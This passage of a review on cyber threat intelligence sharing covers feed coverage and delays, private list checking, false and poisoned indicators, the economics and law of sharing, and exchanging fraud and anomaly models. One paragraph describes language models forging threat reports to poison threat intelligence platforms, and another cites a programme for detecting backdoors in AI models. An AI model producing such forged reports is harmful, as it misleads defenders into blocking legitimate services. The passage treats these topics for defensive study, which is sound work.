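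Feeds seem to do better on control servers. *BotScan* (2026) located 382 live machines that ran botnets, including 183 central control servers, and looked them up in three services. On VirusTotal, 300 of them (79%) were flagged by at least one scanner. URLhaus, a public list of web addresses that spread malware, had 267 (70%), and IBM's X-Force rated only 80 (21%) as malicious. *BotScan* counted the other 302 as "benign" in X-Force, but that label covered every address with a low risk score, so it may include machines IBM knew little about. A recipient who treats a low score as proof of safety would let them through.

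Feeds also lack some indicators that have already appeared elsewhere. *TIBlender* (2026) gathered indicators from social media for 31 days and compared them with six public feeds. Each feed lacked between 83.0% and 99.6% of them. In 18.7% of the 1,126 matches, the indicator appeared on social media first. Some of the missing indicators may have been wrong, so these figures may overstate how much social media would add.

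Delays are long compared with Katti and colleagues' ten minutes. In Li and colleagues' study, most scan feeds listed a typical address one to three days after the telescope first recorded it, and paid feeds were not obviously faster. *A different cup of TI?* (Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues, 2020) found that when two leading vendors listed the same indicator, the slower one was on average more than a month behind, though this result is based on only 44 shared indicators. *Actively Understanding the Dynamics and Risks of the Threat Intelligence Ecosystem* (Galloway, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tracked programs containing marked network indicators as vendors analysed and shared them. Sharing almost always led to action against the threat, but some vendors held indicators back for hours or days, and others shared only part of what they extracted.

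These delays matter less for a control server that stays up for weeks than for an address used against several networks in one afternoon. Buyers also seem less concerned about delays than one might expect. Bouwman and colleagues interviewed 14 professionals who used paid feeds and found that they worried little about coverage and valued small, carefully selected feeds that saved analysts' time. This makes sense given the many false alarms their teams already face.

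Getting more people to share does not automatically improve coverage. The COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition, a volunteer group formed in March 2020, attracted over 4,000 members and published a free list of dangerous domains. *Helping hands* (Bouwman, Le Pochat and colleagues, 2022) reports that only 47 members contributed indicators through its main sharing group, and ten of them supplied 90%. Most of the final list came from security companies. Other defences had acted against 58.4% of the listed domains before they appeared on the list, but against only 25.1% of those related to the pandemic, so the coalition added most in the new area it had set out to cover.

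### Checking a list without revealing it

Both sides of an exchange may want to keep some information private. The holder of a list may not want attackers to learn which servers it has identified, since they would move to new ones. Vendors vet their customers partly for this reason. A member checking its logs against the list may not want to reveal whom its staff and customers contact. Even a single match can be sensitive, because it suggests a breach that may have legal consequences.

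Sending hashes instead of IP addresses offers very little protection. IPv4 has only about 4.3 billion addresses, so a recipient with a modern graphics card can hash them all and compare the results with the list in a few seconds. Adding a random string before hashing does not help, because recipients need the same string to find matches. A secret key shared among members prevents outsiders from doing this, but any member can still try every address. Domain names are harder to guess, though a recipient can start with published lists of registered names.

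Major browsers use Google Safe Browsing to warn about dangerous pages. In the service's standard form, the browser downloads a list of short hash prefixes and checks pages against it locally. If a prefix matches, the browser asks Google for all the full hashes that begin with it. Google learns the prefix but not the exact page, since many pages share the same prefix.

A Bloom filter compresses a whole list into a row of m bits, all initially 0. For each entry, k hash functions pick k positions, and the holder sets those bits to 1. To check an address, a member computes its k positions. If any bit is 0, the address is definitely not on the list. If all are 1, it probably is, but other entries may have set those bits by chance. With n entries, the chance of such a false match is about:

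p ≈ (1 − e^(−kn/m))^k

The false matches hide the list to some extent. Suppose a filter holds 100,000 addresses, and a curious member tries all 4.3 billion. At a false-match rate of 0.1%, that member gets about 4.3 million false matches and 100,000 real ones, so about 2% of the matches are real. But an honest member that checks a million harmless addresses a day also gets about 1,000 false matches. The table shows the effect of making the filter more accurate, using the best number of hash functions each time.

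| False-match rate | Size of filter | False matches per million checks | Share of hits that are real when someone tries every address |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 120 kB | 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 0.1% | 180 kB | 1,000 | 2% |
| 0.01% | 240 kB | 100 | 19% |
| 0.001% | 300 kB | 10 | 70% |

A filter accurate enough for a busy security team therefore reveals most of the list. A standard Bloom filter also cannot store confidence scores or end dates, and the holder must build a new filter to delete a stale entry, because entries share bits.

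Private set intersection avoids this trade-off. It lets a member find out which of its addresses are on someone else's list without either side revealing the rest. One common method works as follows:

1. The member converts each of its addresses x into a number H(x) with a public hash function, raises it to a secret power a, and sends the results.
2. The list holder raises each result to its own secret power b and returns them in the same order. The member now has H(x)^(ab).
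3. The holder also sends its own entries y as H(y)^b, in shuffled order.
4. The member raises these to the power a, which gives H(y)^(ab), and compares the two sets. Equal numbers mean equal addresses.

The arithmetic makes it impractical to work back from a result to the original value or the secret power. The member learns which addresses match and how long the list is, and the holder learns only how many addresses the member submitted. But the method cannot show that the addresses came from the member's logs. Without a limit, a member could submit all 4.3 billion possible addresses and recover the whole list. A cap on submissions prevents that, but an attacker who has joined the group can still check whether the others have found a handful of the attacker's own servers.

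Private information retrieval lets a member look up one database entry without revealing which one. A simple version uses two servers with identical copies of the database. To get entry 5, the member sends one server a random set of entry numbers and sends the other the same set with 5 added, or removed if it was already included. Each server combines the requested entries using XOR, which makes identical items cancel out, and returns the result. When the member combines the two replies the same way, everything cancels except entry 5. Each operator receives what looks like a random set and cannot tell which entry the member wanted, unless the two compare requests. Single-server versions use special encryption, but the server generally has to process the whole database for every request, since skipping an entry would reveal that the member did not want it.

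| Method | What the list holder learns | What the checking member learns |
|---|---|---|
| Plain hashes, checked locally | Nothing | The whole list of IPv4 addresses, by trying each one |
| Hash prefixes | The prefix of each possible match | Whether the item is listed, and other full hashes with the same prefix |
| Bloom filter, checked locally | Nothing | True and false matches, and part of the list by trial |
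| Private set intersection | How many items the member submitted | Which items match, and how long the list is |
| Private information retrieval | That a request took place | The requested entry, and possibly something about others |

None of these methods checks whether an entry is correct. They can make mistakes harder to find, because a member that cannot read the list cannot spot a harmless address in it before using the list.

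### How false indicators get in

A false entry does the most damage when it lists something many people use. In the feeds they studied, Li and colleagues found addresses belonging to GitHub, Dropbox and Bing, as well as thousands on content delivery networks, which serve many unrelated websites from the same machines. A member that blocks such an address cuts off all of those sites. If it only raises an alert, every harmless visit adds to the false alarms, and its analysts already get too many.

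Many false indicators are honest mistakes. Malware often contacts ordinary websites, for example to test whether the machine is online, and an analyst or a program may list those sites as indicators along with the control server. *TagZilla* (2026), which presents a tool for sorting indicators in threat reports, includes a labelled collection with 183 harmless items and 180 related to control servers. Blocking everything in those reports would have blocked slightly more harmless items than items related to control servers.

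Attackers can exploit the same process. An attacker who wants others to block a competitor's website can write malware that contacts it, submit the file to a public scanning service and wait for vendors to extract the address. Galloway and colleagues used a similar route to follow their marked indicators. For attacks that need no reply from the victim, an attacker can also put someone else's address in the sender field. Li and colleagues found at least one address in 33 of the 47 feeds that internet traffic could not reach at the time, which suggests that many providers skipped basic checks. (Some spam feeds may include such addresses deliberately.)

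Language models make it easy to forge entire threat reports, with a plausible attacker, timeline and list of indicators. This is a particular risk for systems that collect text automatically from blogs, forums and social media. *False Alarms, Real Damage* (2025) studies such attacks, but also notes that organisations rarely disclose confirmed poisoning of a threat intelligence platform, so it is hard to know how common poisoning is. A report with one altered address is probably harder to catch than a wholly invented one, because everything else in it is true. Models can also introduce errors without any attacker. In tests by Vasan and colleagues, models struggled to base every claim on the evidence supplied.

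### What the checks catch and what they cost

One defence is to trust some sources more than others. *AuthRank* (2025) tests this with a language model that answers questions from a collection of about 300 excerpts. In each of five cases, the researchers added ten false passages to the collection. In one case, the passages were meant to make the model link the hacking group CozyBear to China, but the model relied on Wikipedia and answered correctly. It also answered correctly in most of the other cases, though five cases are too few to give a reliable success rate. The method also depends on the trusted source being right, and anyone can edit Wikipedia.

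Reputation works differently in a small group, where members can check each other in advance. Katti and colleagues thought that contracts and careful vetting would make members unlikely to lie. But a contract can't stop an attacker who breaks into a trusted member's systems from sending false indicators under that member's name.

Another check is to wait until several sources report the same indicator. If two sources each list a given harmless site by mistake 1% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, both will list it only 0.01% of the time. If one copies the other, the rate stays at 1%. Copying appears to be common. Li and colleagues found that 93% of one feed's addresses also appeared in a larger feed, usually earlier. *Mining the YARA Ecosystem* (2026), a study of shared rules for recognising malicious files, found that the vast majority of 8.4 million rule occurrences across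 1,853 repositories were duplicates. Some systems measure support for an indicator by counting the feeds that list it, so copied entries can make it look better supported than it is.

The COVID-19 coalition used a strict version of this check, which removed much of what volunteers could have added, because new threats are the ones that fewest scanners recognise. The coalition automatically accepted a domain if at least ten VirusTotal scanners flagged it, sent borderline cases to volunteers and dropped domains with fewer than four detections. Only 5.14% of the domains that users contributed through the main sharing group reached the final list. The share of the list that concerned the pandemic fell from up to 73% before the coalition switched to this system to between 1.4% and 3.6% afterwards.

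In return, the coalition's list had few obvious errors. Bouwman and colleagues (2022) visited 250 domains within four hours of their listing and judged three, or about 1%, to be legitimate. However, 71% of the sites were already unavailable, so the error rate among those they could inspect was closer to 4%. They also visited 250 domains from a separate pandemic list by the company DomainTools. About 6% of these showed pandemic-related abuse, compared with 2% on the coalition's list, but 13% were legitimate, including the site of a welding equipment supplier in Wuhan.

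Allow lists prevent the most disruptive mistakes by naming services that members should never block automatically. To test feeds, Li and colleagues built one from 12,009 domains that had stayed among the 25,000 most popular for eight months. Of the 47 feeds, 21 contained at least one address belonging to these domains. An allow list cannot protect a small business that few people visit, a limit that *TagZilla* also acknowledges for its own filter. It can also let malware through, because attackers sometimes store it on popular services such as GitHub. Members can then block the malicious file's full web address without blocking the rest of the site.

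Expiry limits how long a mistake lasts. It suits domains well, because many of the coalition's domains were offline within hours of being listed. But the coalition rarely removed entries, so a domain could stay blocked after its owner had cleaned it up. A correct file hash needs no expiry, because a malicious file does not become harmless, but without expiry a wrong hash can stay on the list indefinitely. Li and colleagues found hashes of Microsoft Office and the Windows calculator listed as malware, although known legitimate software made up less than 1% of every feed.

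The sender of a false STIX indicator can also revoke it, but the revocation only works for members whose software processes it. Anyone who has copied an address from the indicator into a separate blocklist will keep blocking it until they remove it. Members can at least read an indicator and dispute it, which is much harder with poisoned updates that a dishonest member sends to a jointly trained model.

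## Why organisations hold back: law, rivalry and free riding

The hospital that traced its intrusion to 203.0.113.7 had already been attacked, so sharing the address mostly helps other hospitals. The first hospital pays an analyst to prepare the record, risks bad publicity if details leak and may worry about lawsuits. This encourages free riding, in which each organisation collects what others share and contributes little itself.

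### The sharing game in numbers

Suppose ten hospitals form a group, and each could report one incident a month. A report costs the sender $5,000: $2,000 in staff time, $2,000 for the risk of a leak and $1,000 for the risk of a lawsuit. It saves each of the other nine $1,000 in expected losses. (The figures are invented.) The table shows what one hospital gains or loses in a month.

| The hospital's choice | No other hospital shares | All nine others share |
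|---|---|---|
| Share | −$5,000 | +$4,000 |
| Withhold | $0 | +$9,000 |

Withholding leaves the hospital $5,000 better off in both columns. If all ten reason this way, nobody shares, and each misses out on the $4,000 a month it would gain if they all did.

Legal protection that removes the lawsuit risk lowers a hospital's cost of sending a report from $5,000 to $4,000, but the hospital still saves $4,000 by withholding it. Protection changes the decision only if the hospital also gets something back for its own report. If the group's analysts gave it help worth $4,500 in return, the hospital would share with legal protection but not without it.

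Reciprocity can do more. Suppose the group permanently cuts off any member it catches withholding. Let δ be the chance that the group survives for another month, and q the chance each month that the others notice a member withholding. In thousands of dollars:

value of always sharing = 4 ÷ (1 − δ)

value of always withholding = 9 ÷ (1 − δ(1 − q))

If δ is 90%, sharing is worth $40,000 over the life of the group. Withholding is worth $9,000 if the others notice at once, but about $47,000 if they have only a 10% chance of noticing each month. Sharing becomes the better choice once that chance reaches about 14%. If δ is only 50%, sharing is worth $8,000, so withholding is better even if the others notice at once.

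Small, stable groups therefore have an advantage, because their members expect to keep dealing with each other and are more likely to notice when someone never reports anything. They may not know, though, whether that member is withholding reports or has seen no attacks. But each report helps fewer members in a small group, so such a group works best when its members face the same attackers, as in the groups that Katti and colleagues found.

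Exclusion only works if outsiders cannot get the same information. The COVID-19 coalition gave its list to anyone, and very few of its members contributed through the main sharing group, though many of the rest may have had nothing to add. A subsidy of more than $5,000 per report would make sharing worthwhile for an organisation whatever others did. But it would also reward worthless reports, which sharing groups already struggle to filter out.

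### Sharing in place of spending

Firms may hold back even when sharing costs them nothing. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, show this with a model of two firms that each decide how much to spend on security. Each firm minimises:

expected cost = P(x, θx′) × L + x

Here x is the firm's own spending, x′ is its partner's, and θ is the portion of the partner's security knowledge that the partner shares, from 0 to 1. P is the probability of a breach and L is the loss it would cause.

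In the simplest model, what a partner shares is a perfect substitute for the firm's own spending. If each firm would spend $100,000 alone and each shares half of what it knows, both cut their spending to about $66,700. Each also gets the equivalent of about $33,300 from its partner, so its security stays the same at two thirds of the cost.

Suppose one firm stops sharing but its partner does not. Without that firm's help, the partner goes back up to spending $100,000. The firm that stopped sharing gets half the benefit of that spending, so it can cut its own to $50,000, saving another $16,700. Gordon and colleagues conclude that if firms can choose how much to share, the only equilibrium is for neither to share anything.

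Even if a contract forces firms to share, they still spend too little. In another of the paper's examples, a firm's own spending and its partner's shared knowledge each reduce the chance of a breach, with P = 1 ÷ ((x + 1)(θx′ + 1)). With L set at 100 and full sharing, the formula gives these results:

| Arrangement | Spending per firm | Chance of a breach | Expected cost per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
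| No sharing | 9.0 | 10.0% | 19.0 |
| Full sharing, each firm sets its own spending | 3.6 | 4.6% | 8.3 |
| Full sharing, the firms set spending jointly | 4.8 | 2.9% | 7.8 |

Sharing helps a great deal here, but each firm ignores the benefit its spending brings to the other. Sharing can also make breaches slightly more likely. In a third example, firms cut their spending so far that the chance of a breach rises from 0.185% to 0.194%, though they still save more than they lose. A member that has cut its own monitoring also depends more on the accuracy of what others send.

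Gordon and colleagues propose charging each firm for its partner's actual losses, minus a fixed subsidy equal to the losses expected under the best arrangement. Each firm would then bear the full cost of sharing too little information or spending too little on security. But someone would have to verify every loss and know how spending affects each firm's risk, and few companies would agree to pay for a competitor's breach. Gordon and colleagues also mention subsidised insurance and regulation, and warn that badly designed incentives could encourage breaches.

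Thousands of organisations do share, so the prediction of no sharing is too strong, but evidence from the time did show low participation. Gordon and colleagues cite a 2002 survey in which about 48% of respondents notified nobody after an incident and fewer than 10% notified an ISAC.

### When competitors gain from sharing

Competition seems to give firms another reason to hold back, since a rival's breach may bring them customers. Gordon and colleagues left this out of their model, but Gal-Or and Ghose centred theirs on it in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (2005) and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In their model, sharing by one firm leads the other to share more and spend more on security.

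Two firms sell competing products. They first choose how much to spend on security (t) and how much to share (s, from 0 to 1), and then set their prices. The demand for firm 1's product shifts by:

t₁ − k·t₂ + d·t₂·s₂ − g(s₁, s₂)

The first two terms reflect customers' preference for the firm that spends more on security. The third is the extra confidence customers have in firm 1 because it learns from firm 2. The last is the loss from leaks. It grows as firm 1 shares more and shrinks as firm 2 shares more, because leaks about firm 2 send some of its customers to firm 1.

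Some firms believe such leaks do happen. Gal-Or and Ghose report that Next Generation Software Services cut ties in 2003 with CERT, a US centre for reporting security flaws. The company claimed that CERT had passed on details of flaws the company had reported, and that these details had reached potential competitors.

In the model, firms share some information but never all of it, because beyond some point the losses from leaks outweigh the benefits. Larger firms share more, and so do firms whose products are close substitutes. The second result follows from how the firms set prices. When firm 1 shares, demand for firm 2's product rises and firm 2 can charge more, which lets firm 1 raise its price too. Part of the gain from sharing therefore comes from weaker price competition, which is one reason competition authorities take an interest in information exchanges between rivals.

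The two papers differ mainly in whether they assume that customers notice and reward sharing. If the third term is zero or negative (d ≤ 0), the firms in Gal-Or and Ghose's model share nothing either. Their assumption that customers reward sharing is plausible for security vendors, whose large corporate customers care about it. It is less plausible for hospitals, since few patients know whether their hospital belongs to an ISAC. Both papers are theoretical and don't measure how large these effects are in practice.

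### What the US Act protects

The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (often called CISA 2015, but separate from the agency CISA) reduces the legal barriers to sharing. Its official text on GovInfo allows companies to share a "cyber threat indicator or defensive measure" with each other or with the federal government for a cybersecurity purpose, even if another law would otherwise prohibit it. The Act does not require them to share or to act on what others send.

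US law defines an indicator as information "necessary to describe or identify" any of several things, including malicious reconnaissance, a security flaw, a way to defeat a security control, a way to trick a legitimate user, an attacker's control of infected machines, the harm an incident caused, and any other attribute of a threat unless another law forbids disclosing it. The address 203.0.113.7 therefore qualifies, but the names of the patients whose records the attacker saw generally do not. PolicyRisk's *§1501 Definitions* (2026) notes that Congress has since moved the definition to section 650 of the same title of the US Code.

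Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026), a briefing for Congress updated in May 2026, describes the main protections and conditions:

- Nobody can successfully sue a company for monitoring its systems or for sharing and receiving indicators, as long as it follows the Act's rules.
- Companies can exchange this information without breaching antitrust law. The exemption does not cover price-fixing or dividing up markets.
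- Federal and state freedom-of-information laws do not apply to what companies share under the Act. The Act also restricts how regulators can use it.
- Before sharing an indicator, a company must remove anything it knows to be personal information about a specific individual if that information is not directly related to the threat.

According to the same briefing, recent reviews by inspectors general found no case of anyone sharing personal information in breach of the Act.

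### A law renewed for months at a time

The Act expired on 30 September 2025. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) warned that the loss of these protections might discourage sharing. Congress revived them on 12 November, but only until 30 January 2026 (Inside Privacy, *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through January 2026*). They lapsed again for a few days before President Trump signed a second extension on 3 February. It applied retroactively from the original expiry and ran until 30 September 2026 (Wiley Connect, *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*, 2026). A third extension, approved on 2 September, moved the date to 11 December 2026.

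These gaps offer a rough test of how much the legal protections matter. The Congressional Research Service warned that without these protections, private exchange of threat information, and even the market for security services, might collapse. In October 2026, Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) quoted Michael Daniel, who heads a group of companies that share threat intelligence, as saying he had not seen "too much change". Daniel thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from starting to share or expanding their sharing.

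Daniel's account fits the game above. Established members have continuing relationships to protect, while a newcomer faces the legal risk before it has received anything. But the account is weak evidence because it comes from one person and the longest gap lasted about six weeks.

Starks (2026) reports in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* that 35 business groups wrote to congressional leaders on 1 November 2026, asking them to renew the law for ten years. The groups argued that AI had shortened the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use in an attack. The House version of the annual defence bill included a ten-year extension, but the Senate version did not. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible Senate committee, has blocked a long renewal that does not include limits on government pressure over online speech.

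The administration has also tried to encourage reporting without new legislation. On 12 November, its AI task force discussed how operators of critical services could report attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting as 2015 Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Nears* (2026). *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months to boost cyber threat* (Stan, 2026) describes a presidential memo, dated 7 December, that gives federal agencies 12 months to encourage voluntary reports, including of incidents that companies have no legal duty to disclose, and to propose ways to reduce the liability that can follow. Companies remain responsible for fixing the flaws they report.

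The memo cannot replace the Act. A president can use a memo to tell agencies how to use their powers, but not to stop customers from suing a company or to exempt its exchanges with competitors from antitrust law. On 8 December 2026, the Act was still due to expire on 11 December, according to the Korean news report *美, AI 해킹 위협 대응⋯자진 신고 기업 법적 책임 완화 추진* (정, 2026).

### European and British rules

EU law permits and encourages sharing but gives companies no comparable immunity from lawsuits. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies whenever an indicator contains personal data, which can include an IP address. In the Breyer case of 2016, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a visitor's dynamic IP address is personal data for a website operator that has legal means of identifying the visitor. The address of a rented control server is less likely to identify someone than that of an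 infected home computer, which may well do so.

The GDPR does not forbid sharing such data. Recital 49 recognises network security as a legitimate interest, provided the processing is strictly necessary and proportionate. The sender must still weigh that interest against the rights of the people concerned, and can share only the data the purpose requires.

Two newer laws deal with sharing directly. Article 29 of NIS2, a 2022 directive on security in sectors such as energy, transport and health, requires member states to let organisations voluntarily exchange information, including indicators, attack techniques, alerts and advice on configuring detection tools. Organisations must tell their regulator when they join a sharing arrangement. They must also report significant incidents, with a first warning due within 24 hours, but reporting does not in itself increase their liability.

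The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025, has similar rules. Article 45 lets firms exchange threat information within trusted communities, but their arrangements must protect business secrets and personal data, follow competition rules and set conditions for membership. A group can use those conditions to exclude free riders, although DORA does not require it to.

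The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 names network security as an example of a legitimate interest under Britain's version of the GDPR. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, still before Parliament in October 2026, deals mainly with reports to regulators and sharing between public authorities. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the government tabled an amendment on 19 October to help it learn how AI-related security incidents happen. The government also committed to restricting international information sharing to partners in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes alliance (the US, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and Britain). Detailed rules are to follow consultation with industry.

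### Whether a shared model counts as an indicator

All these laws were written for indicators, and it is unclear how far they cover trained models. This matters most in the US, because the Act protects only indicators and defensive measures. A normal model describes harmless activity, so it is hard to classify as information "necessary to describe or identify" a threat. An abnormal model fits that definition better, since it describes activity that a site has set aside as suspicious.

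Both kinds fit more naturally under "defensive measure", which the Act defines broadly as a device, procedure, signature, technique or other measure applied to a computer system to detect, prevent or mitigate a known or suspected threat. Guidance issued in 2016 by the US Departments of Homeland Security and Justice gives the example of an algorithm that searches stored traffic for anomalous patterns, which is much the same as what a finished anomaly model does.

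An update in federated learning is harder to classify, because it may detect nothing until a server combines it with others. A member could argue that it is part of a defensive measure, but neither the Act nor the 2016 guidance settles the point. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Act does not specifically address AI, and that some observers want Congress to expand the definitions. Daniel told Roll Call that the existing definitions could arguably cover much of what AI requires but would benefit from an update. The example was attacks that copy a model's abilities, so Daniel may not have had shared detectors in mind. Lawfare (2025) argued for a simple renewal rather than a debate over new definitions.

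The duty to remove personal information is also difficult to apply to a model. An analyst can delete a patient's name from an indicator but can't delete it from a model in the same way, because no single weight contains it. The duty covers only information that the sender knows to be personal, so a company might argue that it did not know the model contained any. That argument weakens as evidence grows that attackers can sometimes reconstruct training data from a model.

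The definition matters less in the EU, because NIS2's list of what organisations may exchange is open-ended and its reference to configuring detection tools comes close to describing a model. But neither NIS2 nor DORA exempts a shared model from the GDPR, so it matters more whether the model contains personal data.

### Whether a model is personal data

The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Whether someone is identifiable depends on the means anyone is reasonably likely to use to identify them. A profile of one named employee's logins is clearly personal data, even if it contains only statistics, while a model of how much of a hospital's traffic goes to the web probably is not. Most anomaly models are harder to classify, because they learn from addresses, accounts and working hours without storing them as a list.

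The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, said in Opinion 28/2024 that an AI model trained on personal data is not always anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if the risk of someone extracting personal data from it, directly or through queries, is insignificant, and regulators must judge this case by case. Hamburg's data protection authority had taken a more permissive view a few months earlier, arguing that large language models do not store personal data at all.

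The answer may also depend on who holds the model. In September 2025 the Court of Justice ruled, in *EDPS v SRB*, that data with the names replaced by codes are not necessarily personal data for a recipient who has no reasonable means of identifying anyone. The ruling did not concern models, but by the same reasoning an update could be personal data for the hospital that computed it and not for the operator of the server that receives it, if the operator could not use it to identify individuals.

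The law on shared weights and updates is therefore unsettled on both sides of the Atlantic. A European member would be safest treating its model as personal data unless it can show that the risk of extraction is insignificant. It would then need a lawful basis for sharing the model, an agreement on who is responsible for it, and safeguards if any recipient is in a country whose data protection the EU does not recognise as adequate.

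## Exchanging anomaly models that were trained separately

Researchers were testing the exchange of trained models well before most of these laws existed. In the 1990s, banks had competitive and legal reasons not to pool their card records, even though the same criminals could attack any of them. Columbia University's JAM project (Java Agents for Meta-learning) tested a scheme in which each bank would train fraud detectors on its own records and then exchange them with the other banks.

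### Two banks and their fraud detectors

Chase and First Union each gave the project 500,000 card transactions from October 1995 to September 1996, labelled as fraudulent or legitimate. Prodromidis and Stolfo, in *Agent-Based Distributed Learning Applied to Fraud Detection* (1999), describe the experiment:

1. The researchers split each bank's records into 12 parts and ran five learning programs on each part. This produced 60 classifiers per bank, each of which labels a transaction as fraud or not.
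2. They simulated six sites per bank, each holding two parts of the records. A site imported the 50 classifiers trained at its own bank's other sites and all 60 from the other bank. It left out its own ten, which had already seen the local records.
3. The site ran the imported classifiers on half of its records. It then trained a further model, here called the combiner, on their verdicts and the correct answers, so that the combiner learned which classifiers to trust.
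4. The site tested the combiner on the other half.

The two banks' records did not quite match. Chase had two numerical fields that First Union lacked, and the banks counted one type of event over different periods. The researchers rescaled the counts and trained small "bridging" models on Chase's data to estimate the missing fields from the fields both banks had. When First Union's classifiers ran at Chase, they ignored the extra fields.

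The researchers measured success mainly in money. Catching a fraud saves the amount of the transaction minus the cost of investigating it, while a false alarm wastes the cost of the investigation. A perfect detector would have saved $1,470,000 on Chase's test data and $1,085,000 on First Union's. Stolfo, Fan and colleagues (2000), in *Cost-based Modeling for Fraud and Intrusion Detection*, report these results:

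| Detector | Savings at Chase | Savings at First Union |
|---|---|---|
| Chase's commercial system, at its best setting | $682,000 | – |
| Best single classifier | $840,000 | $828,000 |
| Combiner with the bank's own 50 classifiers | $818,000 | $944,000 |
| Combiner with 110 classifiers from both banks | $800,000 | $963,000 |

Exchange therefore saved First Union an extra $19,000, or 2%, and cost Chase $18,000. First Union gained far more from combining its own classifiers, which saved $116,000 more than the best single one. The researchers attribute the difference between the banks to the two missing fields, which were very important for spotting fraud at Chase and which First Union's classifiers had never learned to use. Chase's classifiers were useful at First Union only with the bridging models. Without them, First Union's combiner saved $942,000, slightly less than with no exchange.

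The dollar figures may understate the benefit to First Union. The gap between its detection rate and its false-positive rate widened from 83 to 90 percentage points, while Chase's stayed at 62. The classifiers and combiners were trained to avoid mistakes without taking into account how much each mistake cost.

Prodromidis and Stolfo also tried dropping the less useful classifiers. At Chase, the best selection had only five classifiers and saved $903,000 whether or not First Union's classifiers were available, so it probably included none of them. At First Union, dropping classifiers reduced the gain from exchange to $13,000.

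Stolfo and colleagues concluded that combining models from several banks improves detection. Their data clearly support combining models, but the only evidence for exchanging them is a modest gain at one of the two banks. The records also contained 15–20% fraud, far more than banks normally see, so the false-positive rates would be hard to tolerate in practice.

Similar methods are still in use. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes a programme to detect backdoors hidden in AI models. Combiners that used detectors from several teams made smaller errors than those limited to one team's. As at Chase, a small selection of detectors did almost as well as the full set, with an error score of 0.149 against 0.148 in one test.

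### Cleaning the training data by vote

JAM's combiner needs labelled records from the site where it will run. Banks have them because customers report fraud, but network defenders rarely know which past requests were attacks. An anomaly model trained on those requests may treat the attacks among them as normal.

In 2008, Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues, in *Casting out Demons*, proposed a way to clean the training data without labels. They assumed that a particular attack usually appears in only a small part of a long recording. They tested the method on 500 hours of traffic from three web hosts:

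1. They cut the first 300 hours into three-hour slices and trained a small normal model on each. Most of these 100 "micro-models" should never have seen a given attack.
2. They tested every packet from the next 100 hours against all the micro-models. Each micro-model voted 0 if the packet looked normal and 1 if it looked abnormal.
3. They calculated a score for each packet, which is the weighted share of votes for abnormal:

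   score = (1/W) × Σ wᵢLᵢ

Here Lᵢ is the vote of micro-model i, wᵢ is its weight and W is the sum of the weights. The weights can be equal or reflect how many packets each micro-model learned from.
4. They trained a cleaned normal model on the packets that scored at or below a threshold V, and an abnormal model on the rest.
5. They tested the cleaned model on the last 100 hours.

Suppose V is 0.35 and all votes count equally. If an attack appears in 10 of the 100 slices, the other 90 micro-models flag it, so it scores 0.90 and goes into the abnormal model. If it appears in 70 slices, only 30 micro-models flag it, so it scores 0.30 and passes as normal.

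Cleaning greatly improved Anagram, the detector described earlier that stores short byte sequences from normal traffic. When it learned from the raw recordings, it detected none of the attacks on any of the three hosts, because the recordings already contained the same attacks. After cleaning, it detected every attack, with false-positive rates between 0.10% and 0.34%. PayL, which compares byte frequencies, also improved but still missed between 13% and 39% of the attacks.

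Even Anagram's false-positive rate of 0.10% produces many false alarms. The busiest host received about 775,000 packets in the test period, including 99 attacks. Roughly 775 harmless packets set off alarms, so only about one alarm in nine was real. Cretu and colleagues would send flagged packets to a shadow honeypot, as Song and colleagues also suggested. One such system takes 44 times as long as the normal server to process a request, but since only one request in a thousand goes there, the average delay rises by about 4%.

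### Repairing one member's model with another's

The vote fails if an attacker keeps sending the same attack for weeks. Cretu and colleagues added one attack packet to every slice and to the traffic used for the cleaned model. Detection fell from 100% to between 29% and 38%, depending on the host.

A site in this position cannot find the problem in its own data, because the attack has become part of its normal traffic. Another site that saw the attack only briefly will have put it in its abnormal model. Cretu and colleagues therefore proposed that members exchange abnormal models and use them to correct their normal ones. Members would not exchange normal models, because these describe traffic particular to each site.

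The direct method removes from a site's normal model everything that also appears in another member's abnormal model:

M_cross = M_san − ∪(M_abn,i ∩ M_san)

M_san is the site's cleaned normal model, M_abn,i is the abnormal model from member i, and M_cross is the corrected result. In Anagram, each model is a set of byte sequences. Suppose a site's normal model contains the sequences A, B, C and D. One member's abnormal model contains C, which comes from an attack, and another's contains D, which is unusual there but harmless. The corrected model contains only A and B, so the site can now detect the attack but will also treat D as suspicious.

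The indirect method works with packets, so it suits models that are not simple sets. The site tests each packet that its normal model accepted against the other members' abnormal models. If any of those models recognises a packet, the site moves it to its own abnormal data. The site then trains a new normal model on the remaining packets. D stays in the normal model if it also appears in packets that no abnormal model recognises.

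The researchers tested both methods by poisoning one of the three hosts at a time with each of four attacks. The table shows the averages.

| | Host "www1" | Host "www" | Host "lists" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate, poisoned | 45% | 52% | 48% |
| Detection rate after exchange, either method | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| False-positive rate, poisoned | 0.10% | 0.27% | 0.25% |
| False-positive rate, direct method | 0.24% | 0.71% | 0.48% |
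| False-positive rate, indirect method | 0.10% | 0.26% | 0.10% |
| Running time, direct method | 14 seconds | 26 seconds | 17 seconds |
| Running time, indirect method | 33 minutes | 29 minutes | 11 minutes |

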